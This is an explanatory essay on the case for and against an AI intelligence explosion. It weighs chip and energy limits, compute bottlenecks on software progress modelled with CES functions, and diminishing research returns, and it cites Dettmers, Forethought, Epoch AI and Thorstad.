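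Lower precision is the clearest example. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, a 16-bit number 65,536 and a 4-bit number only 16. Neural networks work surprisingly well with less precise numbers. Each time designers halve the number of bits, a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second, and each number takes up half the memory. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which gives an eightfold gain. Only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit, and the loss of accuracy becomes harder to tolerate with each one.

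Dettmers is known for his research on low-precision arithmetic. He believes this research has already identified the best formats, so any further change would improve either speed or memory use and worsen the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider continued gains from shorter numbers implausible. They found that "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress that mixes different precisions, gives a rate of improvement nearly twice their own estimate.

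Hennessy also supports this part of the argument. His slides describe the first decade of specialised AI chips as nearly over, with "easy gains largely harvested". But he also suggests, with a question mark, that AGI might arrive in five to ten years. Someone can therefore believe that chips will be harder to improve without accepting Dettmers's conclusion about AI.

### Why Dettmers expects scaling to end

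When single chips stop improving, engineers can still improve the rack, a cabinet in which many chips work together as one machine. As a language model writes, the system stores intermediate results for all earlier words in a key-value cache and reads them again for every new word. Moving this cache quickly between chips is one of the main problems in running large models. Dettmers thinks that there is essentially one best way to arrange the hardware for this, and that improvements to racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.

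Dettmers holds that each equal step of progress takes a multiple of the resources the previous step took. While chips kept getting cheaper, developers could afford this with modest increases in spending. Once chips stop getting cheaper, developers can only make progress by spending more, and the cost grows exponentially. He expected further scaling to become physically infeasible after one or two more years.

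He also denies that a superintelligence could overcome these limits. In his view, the only improvements left in chips are better high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and better ways of packaging several pieces of silicon. Progress on memory depends on development, manufacturing and testing, and he does not expect a cleverer designer to speed these up. He calls superintelligence a fantasy because its supporters treat intelligence as something abstract that can improve itself without physical resources.

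### Fu's reply

Dan Fu published a reply within days. He leads the team at the company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that control a GPU. In the reply, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks developers are far from reaching them.

He points first to wasted capacity. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed. Finished models often use less than 10% when answering users. Better programs, and hardware designed together with them, could recover some of this capacity. Developers had also hardly begun to train models with 4-bit numbers, so they could still gain from the last item on Dettmers's list even if chips stopped improving.

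This is a good reply to the claim that only a year or two of progress was left, but the gain is limited. Raising utilization from 20% to a perfect 100% would multiply useful computing by five, and that could happen only once. Some of the waste also comes from the problem Dettmers describes, in which arithmetic circuits sit idle until data arrives. Fu's low figures for answering users are therefore partly evidence for the memory bottleneck. Kernels can reduce the idle time by moving data less often, but they cannot make the memory faster.

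Fu's other main point is that current models show what older hardware could do. A host of the podcast Limitless describes how long it took to put Blackwell, the generation of chips Nvidia announced in March 2024, into use. Nvidia had to correct a design flaw that summer and began shipping to the leading AI companies around the end of the year. The companies then needed another 6 to 12 months to power up the chips. The models available in December 2025 therefore mostly reflected the capabilities of older machines rather than Blackwell's.

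The two men debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast, in the episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* They still disagreed about hardware, but both thought AI's effects depend on how widely people use it, and both recommended AI agents for everyday work. Fu said agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he regards as one of the hardest programming tasks. If he is right, AI can already help recover the capacity he says is being wasted.

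### Four different limits

The claim that computing is "near its limits" can refer to limits set by the laws of physics, silicon technology, what factories can produce, or the supply of electricity and money.

#### Physical law

Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit applies to computers as well as brains. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough note, assumes that one 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. On that assumption, a computer running at Landauer's minimum could perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times more than the 10¹³ or so that current chips perform. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit, but nobody has built a practical AI chip this way.

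The speed of light limits how closely distant chips can work together. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock tick of an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, so a signal would need at least 3,000 ticks to cross a data centre 500 metres long. This delay would be a serious obstacle to making a single very large mind think extremely fast, but it does not limit the total computing that chips can do on tasks that divide into separate parts.

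#### Silicon technology

Ordinary silicon chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the least energy such chips could use in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. Their central estimate was a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as efficient as the processors of 2023. The uncertainty is large. They put the minimum number of transistors that must switch for each operation anywhere between 30 and 3,000.

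A 200-fold gain takes between seven and eight doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs at constant 32-bit precision, which would bring silicon to its limit around 2044. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a faster rate for the best Nvidia chips, one doubling every 1.6 years, which would bring the limit forward to about 2035. But their figure includes the change from 32 to 16 bits and the introduction of Tensor Cores, so 2044 is more realistic if progress continues at all. Engineers may also find the last doublings too difficult or expensive to achieve.

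This estimate is the best reason to doubt that GPUs can no longer improve meaningfully. Dettmers could answer that a theoretical maximum is a poor guide to what a factory can produce at a reasonable price. Nvidia, for example, has to join two pieces of silicon to make one Blackwell chip, because a single piece has reached roughly the largest area that chip-making equipment can print. This doubles the silicon without making either piece better, and buyers have to pay for both.

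#### Factories and memory

The supply of chips and memory is already limiting AI. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that sharply rising demand for AI in early 2026 pushed up prices across the supply chain, including for DRAM and NAND, the two main kinds of memory chip.

Computing power has also become more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis found that the rental price of an H100 rose 40% over the same period. The increases resumed in the autumn. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October, although the chip was four years old. Thunder Compute (2026), which rents out GPUs, found that prices for several newer models rose by 9% to 15% between early August and December.

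A shortage of this kind can last for years, but high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which can end it. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that demand for computing will exceed supply through 2029. Such a shortage would slow an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s but matter much less to one in the 2040s.

#### Electricity and money

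The largest AI data centre by power capacity in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's figures include the chips and their servers but not the cooling. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt data centre can take two years or less to build.

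Dettmers makes a comparison with the human brain, which he thinks cannot grow larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply both her own brain and a bigger one in the child. Data centres do not have this limit. The one at New Carlisle has enough power for about 50 million brains at 20 watts each. Forethought estimated that AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and could perhaps use a hundred times more. If AI's consumption doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to grow that much. Further growth would require far more electricity than existing grids could supply, though sunlight could provide enough energy to generate it.

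Money may run short sooner. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Performance per dollar has been growing about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on the largest site must grow about 2.2-fold a year to make up the difference. Five more years at that pace would multiply spending by about 50. Rapidly growing revenue can pay for some of this. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about one quarter of 2026, but no company can sustain that growth for long. Once spending levels off, computing capacity will grow only as fast as chips improve and old ones need replacing.

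### Dettmers's predictions a year later

The claim that price-performance peaked in 2018 is the easiest to check. Epoch AI calculated that the performance buyers got for each dollar they spent on AI chips, after inflation, rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. The measure removes most of the effect of lower precision by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that only does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain.

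The price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen much faster, but this doesn't show how much chips have improved, because better software also lowers the price.

Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A longer comparison using the same Epoch AI data is more informative.

| Nvidia chip | Generation introduced | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
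|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | about 0.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.65 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.80 in 2023, 1.00 in 2025 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |

Performance per dollar rose about tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100, mostly after Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. It rose 2.7-fold in the next four years, from the A100 to the GB200. The GB300 seems to do better, but it is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which raises its score even on this measure. Performance per dollar has therefore kept improving since 2018, but more slowly once Nvidia had made the largest one-off change.

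Consumer graphics cards provide another test. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots their theoretical speed against their purchase price. Ponce's redrawn version of the chart in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* shows the best performance per dollar rising about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2022, most steeply after 2017. Lower precision cannot explain this rise, since the speeds are all for 32-bit calculations.

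All these figures are theoretical peaks, and Dettmers makes the good point that fast arithmetic helps little if the memory cannot keep up. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar in the best Nvidia GPUs grew by only 5.6% a year between 2007 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate it takes almost 13 years to double. Dettmers's claim is much closer to the truth for work that depends on memory, such as writing long replies for a few users. Training depends more on arithmetic, so it has gained more from newer chips.

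His forecast that developers had one or two years of scaling left looks too pessimistic. When he published the essay, the largest AI data centre had computing power equivalent to about 370,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. By late May 2026 the largest had the equivalent of about 760,000, and projects already under way would raise that to 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Colossus 2 in Tennessee had the most computing capacity by November. Some of the planned sites may open late or never, but growth did not stop in the first year, and companies are spending heavily on the assumption that it will continue past the second.

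Dettmers had also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, after which models would no longer improve in important ways. Customer demand is evidence against this, though only indirect. SemiAnalysis attributes the run on GPUs in early 2026 partly to soaring demand for Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 Opus and its programming agent, Claude Code. But people may also find new uses for models that have improved only a little, and demand does not show how much of any improvement came from more chips and how much from better training methods.

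He was right to single out memory, whose price has risen. But he also warned that expensive data centres could quickly lose their value if small developers caught up by using better software, and owners of old GPUs were instead able to raise their prices. He gave rack-level gains until 2027 to end, so his deadline has not fully passed. Companies were still finding improvements in late 2026, when SemiAnalysis judged that Amazon's new Trainium3 chip offered more performance for its total cost than Nvidia's GB300.

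### Whether a superintelligence could speed up hardware

Dettmers's most important claim for an intelligence explosion is that a superintelligence could not improve chips much either, but he gives little argument for it. If silicon still has room for a 200-fold gain in efficiency, better designers would have improvements left to find, and they might also discover a replacement for silicon of the kind Kurzweil expected. Forethought distinguishes AI that designs better chips from AI and robots that build more of them. Both could produce large gains before reaching a physical limit.

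Dettmers's argument is stronger on speed. Even a perfect chip design must be manufactured, tested and installed in a data centre with enough power. Blackwell took roughly a year and a half to go from announcement to widespread use in training, and its designers had done most of their work before the announcement. Suppose that AI cut design time to zero, each generation doubled efficiency and the remaining steps still took 18 months. A 200-fold gain would then take more than 11 years. Progress would be faster if AI also improved the factories or if each generation brought a larger gain, but it would still be far slower than the last stages of the speed explosion, in which new computers arrive within days or minutes.

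A feedback loop that depends on new chips is therefore more likely to take years or decades than months. This delay does not apply to AI systems that improve only their own programs, because they can run on chips that companies have already installed. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

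## Whether better software can do the work of more chips

In this debate, software means everything in an AI system except the hardware, including training algorithms, training data and the methods a finished model uses to reason. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an intelligence explosion that comes from better software running on existing chips. The main objection is that people and machines both need chips to test new ideas, so a fixed supply of chips would limit progress no matter how many artificial researchers there were.

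### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips, and using robots to build more chips. The table gives Forethought's estimates of how far each could go before reaching physical limits, alongside rough figures for how long one round of improvement takes today.

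| Loop | Usual time for one round | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | hours to weeks for an experiment, months for a new model | about 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | one to several years for a new generation | about 10⁶-fold, including 200-fold within present silicon technology |
| Chip production | several years for a factory, up to two for a data centre | about 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth, 10¹⁴-fold with all the sun's energy |

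Software improvements have by far the shortest delay, and on these estimates they also have more room for progress than anything else people could do on Earth. Growth in chip production may even slow as production expands. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the wait for more.

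### The compute bottleneck

Researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team working several times faster can write and debug its code in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a cluster of chips to test the idea.

If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million artificial ones and bought no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before. The million could choose their experiments more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early, but eventually they would be using every chip as well as possible. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might say that progress would at least stay very fast from then on. A sceptic would answer that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes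 more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed number of chips slows down.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other, called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute for research and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight *a* sets the relative importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input caps the pace of progress.

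With *a* = 0.5, ρ = −1 and compute held at 1, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). Ten times as much labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it twice as fast. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times as fast. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when only labour grows.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
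|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about −0.4 for US manufacturing and concluded that, at a similar value, a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

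### Forethought's reply

Forethought calls the compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, but thinks economists' estimates overstate it. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

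The bottleneck may also weaken over time. Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms invent new methods that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years to do this, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks. They would also need to find only one method that works with few chips, such as learning from very small experiments or building better tools around existing models.

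Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If a new algorithm trains a model of a given ability with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Better software would then increase both inputs in the formula, but the objection depends on one of them staying fixed.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. As software improves, companies train more capable models instead of cheaper ones, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run does not rise. Forethought replies that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and the world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments. Progress did not slow. This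 is a good argument against an absolute bottleneck, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stayed fixed, because the largest runs were growing throughout that period and some new methods may have worked only at the larger scale.

Forethought also finds the implied ceilings on the speed of software progress implausibly low. If ρ were −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress six times faster than it is today. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so it puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range relies on the judgement of people who work on AI about a situation nobody has seen, so the warning against extrapolating too far applies to it as well.

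Forethought concludes that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages but might well do so later. Even early on, the compute bottleneck would noticeably reduce the speed-up. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32-fold with ρ = 0 but 10-fold with ρ = −0.2, which is about two-thirds less.

Forethought tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that a software explosion happens despite the bottleneck. It defines a software explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips, so software that gets the same result with half the computing doubles it. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year from all causes combined,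 so a software explosion would fit at least five years of progress at that rate into one year.

### Evidence from four AI companies

The economists' estimates came from other industries. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate for AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips and researchers can easily substitute for each other, the companies should have used far more computing per employee as a result.

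Whitfill and Wu report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit. If it is below 1, compute is a bottleneck. When they measured compute as raw computing power, they estimated σ = 2.58. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, they estimated σ = −0.10. The price of these experiments had risen faster than wages because the largest models had grown so much, yet companies did not shift their spending from experiments to staff. The true value of σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

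Both results rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption nearly fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance and could make that estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the near-zero result depends entirely on changes in the companies' headcounts, which include sales and office staff.

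The encouraging result is not secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of computing another way, their raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, although they describe their checks as giving similar answers. The lower estimate is slightly on the bottleneck side of 1, but the difference is within the margin of error. With equal weights in the CES formula, it would limit progress to about 325 times its current speed, a high ceiling that is within Forethought's preferred range.

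### Newer estimates

A shortage of compute can stop an intelligence explosion even if there is no ceiling on what extra labour can add. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered this case (ρ = 0) and estimated that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on people. On this basis, eight times as many researchers with the same amount of compute only double the research effort.

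An explosion requires each doubling of research effort to at least double software efficiency; otherwise, each round is slower than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives earlier central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 efficiency doublings per doubling of effort. Ho and Whitfill's correction divides these figures by three, which puts them all below the threshold of 1. Forethought, by contrast, thought returns were comfortably high enough when ρ = 0. The correction assumes that better software increases the number of artificial researchers but not the number of experiments they can run, and Forethought rejects this assumption.

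The economist Phil Trammell (2026) identifies a limit that would remain even if chips were plentiful in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join in. But some calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once without making any one finish sooner. A million researchers must also avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

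Artificial researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew. Trammell expects this to bring a large, one-time gain. The outcome then depends on how quickly researchers find better ways to divide up the work. If those methods keep pace with the number of researchers, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may be delayed, or AI research may settle at a higher but steady rate of growth. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion, and says almost nobody has studied how fast these methods improve.

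Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the whole loop is, in which better AI speeds up AI research. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would keep accelerating, with no extra chips or people, if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents launched.

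On that estimate a software explosion had not begun, though Cunningham and colleagues found that the gain per point had been rising. They warn that it could fall again if experiments run short of chips. In their model the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. If 1% better algorithms make models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable models find improvements 0.8% faster, then 1% better algorithms lead to improvements being found only 0.4% faster.

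In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still described the evidence on compute as mixed. Some new models leave this question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only when AI researchers can replace human ones, and omits the chips they need for experiments.

Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself, rather than another analysis of company accounts. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. But results from small models may not hold at the largest scale.

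### How far software could improve

Forethought reached its figure of 10¹³ by comparing AI training with human learning. It assumed that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and guessed in early 2025 that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ to train. If each operation were equally useful, software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. People also spend little of their lives studying, often from poor material, and evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible learning method. Forethought estimated that these factors could add between 4 and 12 further orders of magnitude, and took the midpoint.

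The estimate depends on how much computing the brain does. The figure of 10²⁴ fits Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Dettmers were right, a person would use about 10³⁰ operations in 30 years, more than Forethought assumed for GPT-6, and the first five orders of magnitude would disappear. Forethought's later paper estimated that gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would still be available once AI has taken over AI research. Even the lowest figure is a millionfold gain, so the limit on software improvements is probably too distant to prevent an explosion by itself.

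Progress so far has used up only a small part of that room. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects similar figures: Epoch AI found that the requirement halved every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the gain at fourfold. The post also warns that some kinds of improvement, such as fitting a program to a particular chip, always have a ceiling. Programmers do a lot of this fitting just to make full use of faster chips.

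### How much of the fall in cost is software

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than you would expect from these figures. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

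Cheaper hardware explains little of this. Roodman and Bye found that AI was getting cheaper six times faster than computing. If they mean the rate of exponential decline, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in AI chip performance per dollar. That leaves an annual factor of almost nine, but not all of it comes from software. When only one company can reach a score, it can charge a high price until competitors catch up. This may be why costs fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

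Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of a given score fell between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Since the factors multiply, this is between about half and two-thirds of the fall in their own data. Applied to Roodman and Bye's figure, the division would be roughly

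13 ≈ 1.5 (hardware) × 3 (algorithms) × 2.9 (everything else)

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 43% of the fall and hardware for about 16%. The rest includes lower profit margins and perhaps software gains that the threefold estimate misses. Software's share is therefore at least about 43%, and it could be as high as about 84% if lower margins played no part.

Some estimates of software progress are much higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discusses figures between about 16-fold and 60-fold. These estimates measure how quickly developers can reproduce existing abilities, often with a much smaller model. They do not measure how quickly new abilities arrive, which an intelligence explosion would also require.

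A lower price for a test question may not mean a lower price for finished work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found that the price of AI services of constant quality only about halved each year, and that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models produce much more text before they answer. The number of artificial researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends on how much computing each completed task takes, so a 13-fold fall in the price of a benchmark score does not mean 13 times as many researchers.

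At its recent rate of threefold a year, software would take about ten and a half years to improve 100,000-fold. Forethought's software explosion would achieve this in one year, so progress would have to average more than ten times as fast. In the CES table, that speed is impossible with ρ = −0.4, however many researchers there are. With ρ = −0.2, it would require about a thousand times today's research labour, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

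## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Research usually gets harder as a field advances, because people make the easiest discoveries first. AI systems that design their successors will face the same problem, so progress will speed up only if their ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that ability will keep pace. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect that it will. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours.

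### Thorstad's case

Many quantities grow faster and faster for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a period of accelerating growth is poor evidence that the acceleration will last, and that people who predict an intelligence explosion need unusually strong evidence.

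He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), his source, divides the total research spending of the main chip and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, so the productivity of chip research fell by 6.8% a year. Thorstad expects AI systems doing research to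 meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it. The one exception he makes is that human researchers have ever more existing knowledge to learn, which AI would handle much better.

He also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous, the remaining tenth still takes as long as before, so the program runs at most ten times faster. The compute bottleneck and the time it takes to mine materials and build factories are obstacles of this kind.

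Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In the program example, speeding up 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the limit on the overall speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The result depends on automation continuing to spread, but the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

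Thorstad also argues that ability rises slowly even when hardware improves fast. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power people used grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to improve faster than exponentially.

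He finds little in Chalmers's argument to outweigh these points. Chalmers's example of Alan Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains will stay proportionate over many later generations.

### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's reply

Some AI researchers share Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves. He gave six objections to an intelligence explosion, and Yampolskiy (2017) answered each in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

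Walsh thought one of his best objections was that doing a task well differs from getting better at learning. Deep-learning systems had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them improve deep learning. Yampolskiy thought this was probably the strongest of the six objections, but replied that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. The objection is weaker now because, as Ord notes, developers have used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks, and to help write the code for new AI systems.

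Walsh also pointed out that some problems grow harder much faster than computers improve. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. He acknowledged that this limit mostly applies to finding exact solutions in the worst case, while AI usually looks for good approximate ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects. A chess player who sees slightly further ahead than an opponent may win nearly every game.

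On diminishing returns, Walsh used the example of gains that halve each time, so that their total never passes a fixed limit. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the harmonic series:

1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … = ∞

This is correct, but the sum grows extremely slowly. If the first system has an intelligence of 1 and its successors add ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, reaching 100 takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ generations. The series could produce an explosion only if the generations also became extremely short.

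### The growth equation

Economists and AI forecasters often describe the contest between ability and difficulty with one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here *A* is the capability of AI, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and *k* sets the initial pace. The exponent *r* determines what happens when capability doubles:

- If *r* is 1, progress also doubles. *A* keeps growing by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth.
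- If *r* is below 1, progress less than doubles. *A* still grows without limit, but the percentage falls each year.
- If *r* is above 1, progress more than doubles. The percentage rises, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, this factor is about 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into less than eight years:

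1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … ≈ 7.7

With *r* = 0.8, the factor is about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table shows how many years *A* needs to reach various multiples of its starting level if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 20 | 100 | never |
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 20 | never |
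| 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

The three cases look similar until *A* has grown tenfold, so telling them apart in the early years would require very accurate data. By the time *A* has grown a millionfold, the slowest case has taken 14 times as long as the fastest.

Most recent estimates of *r* rely on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

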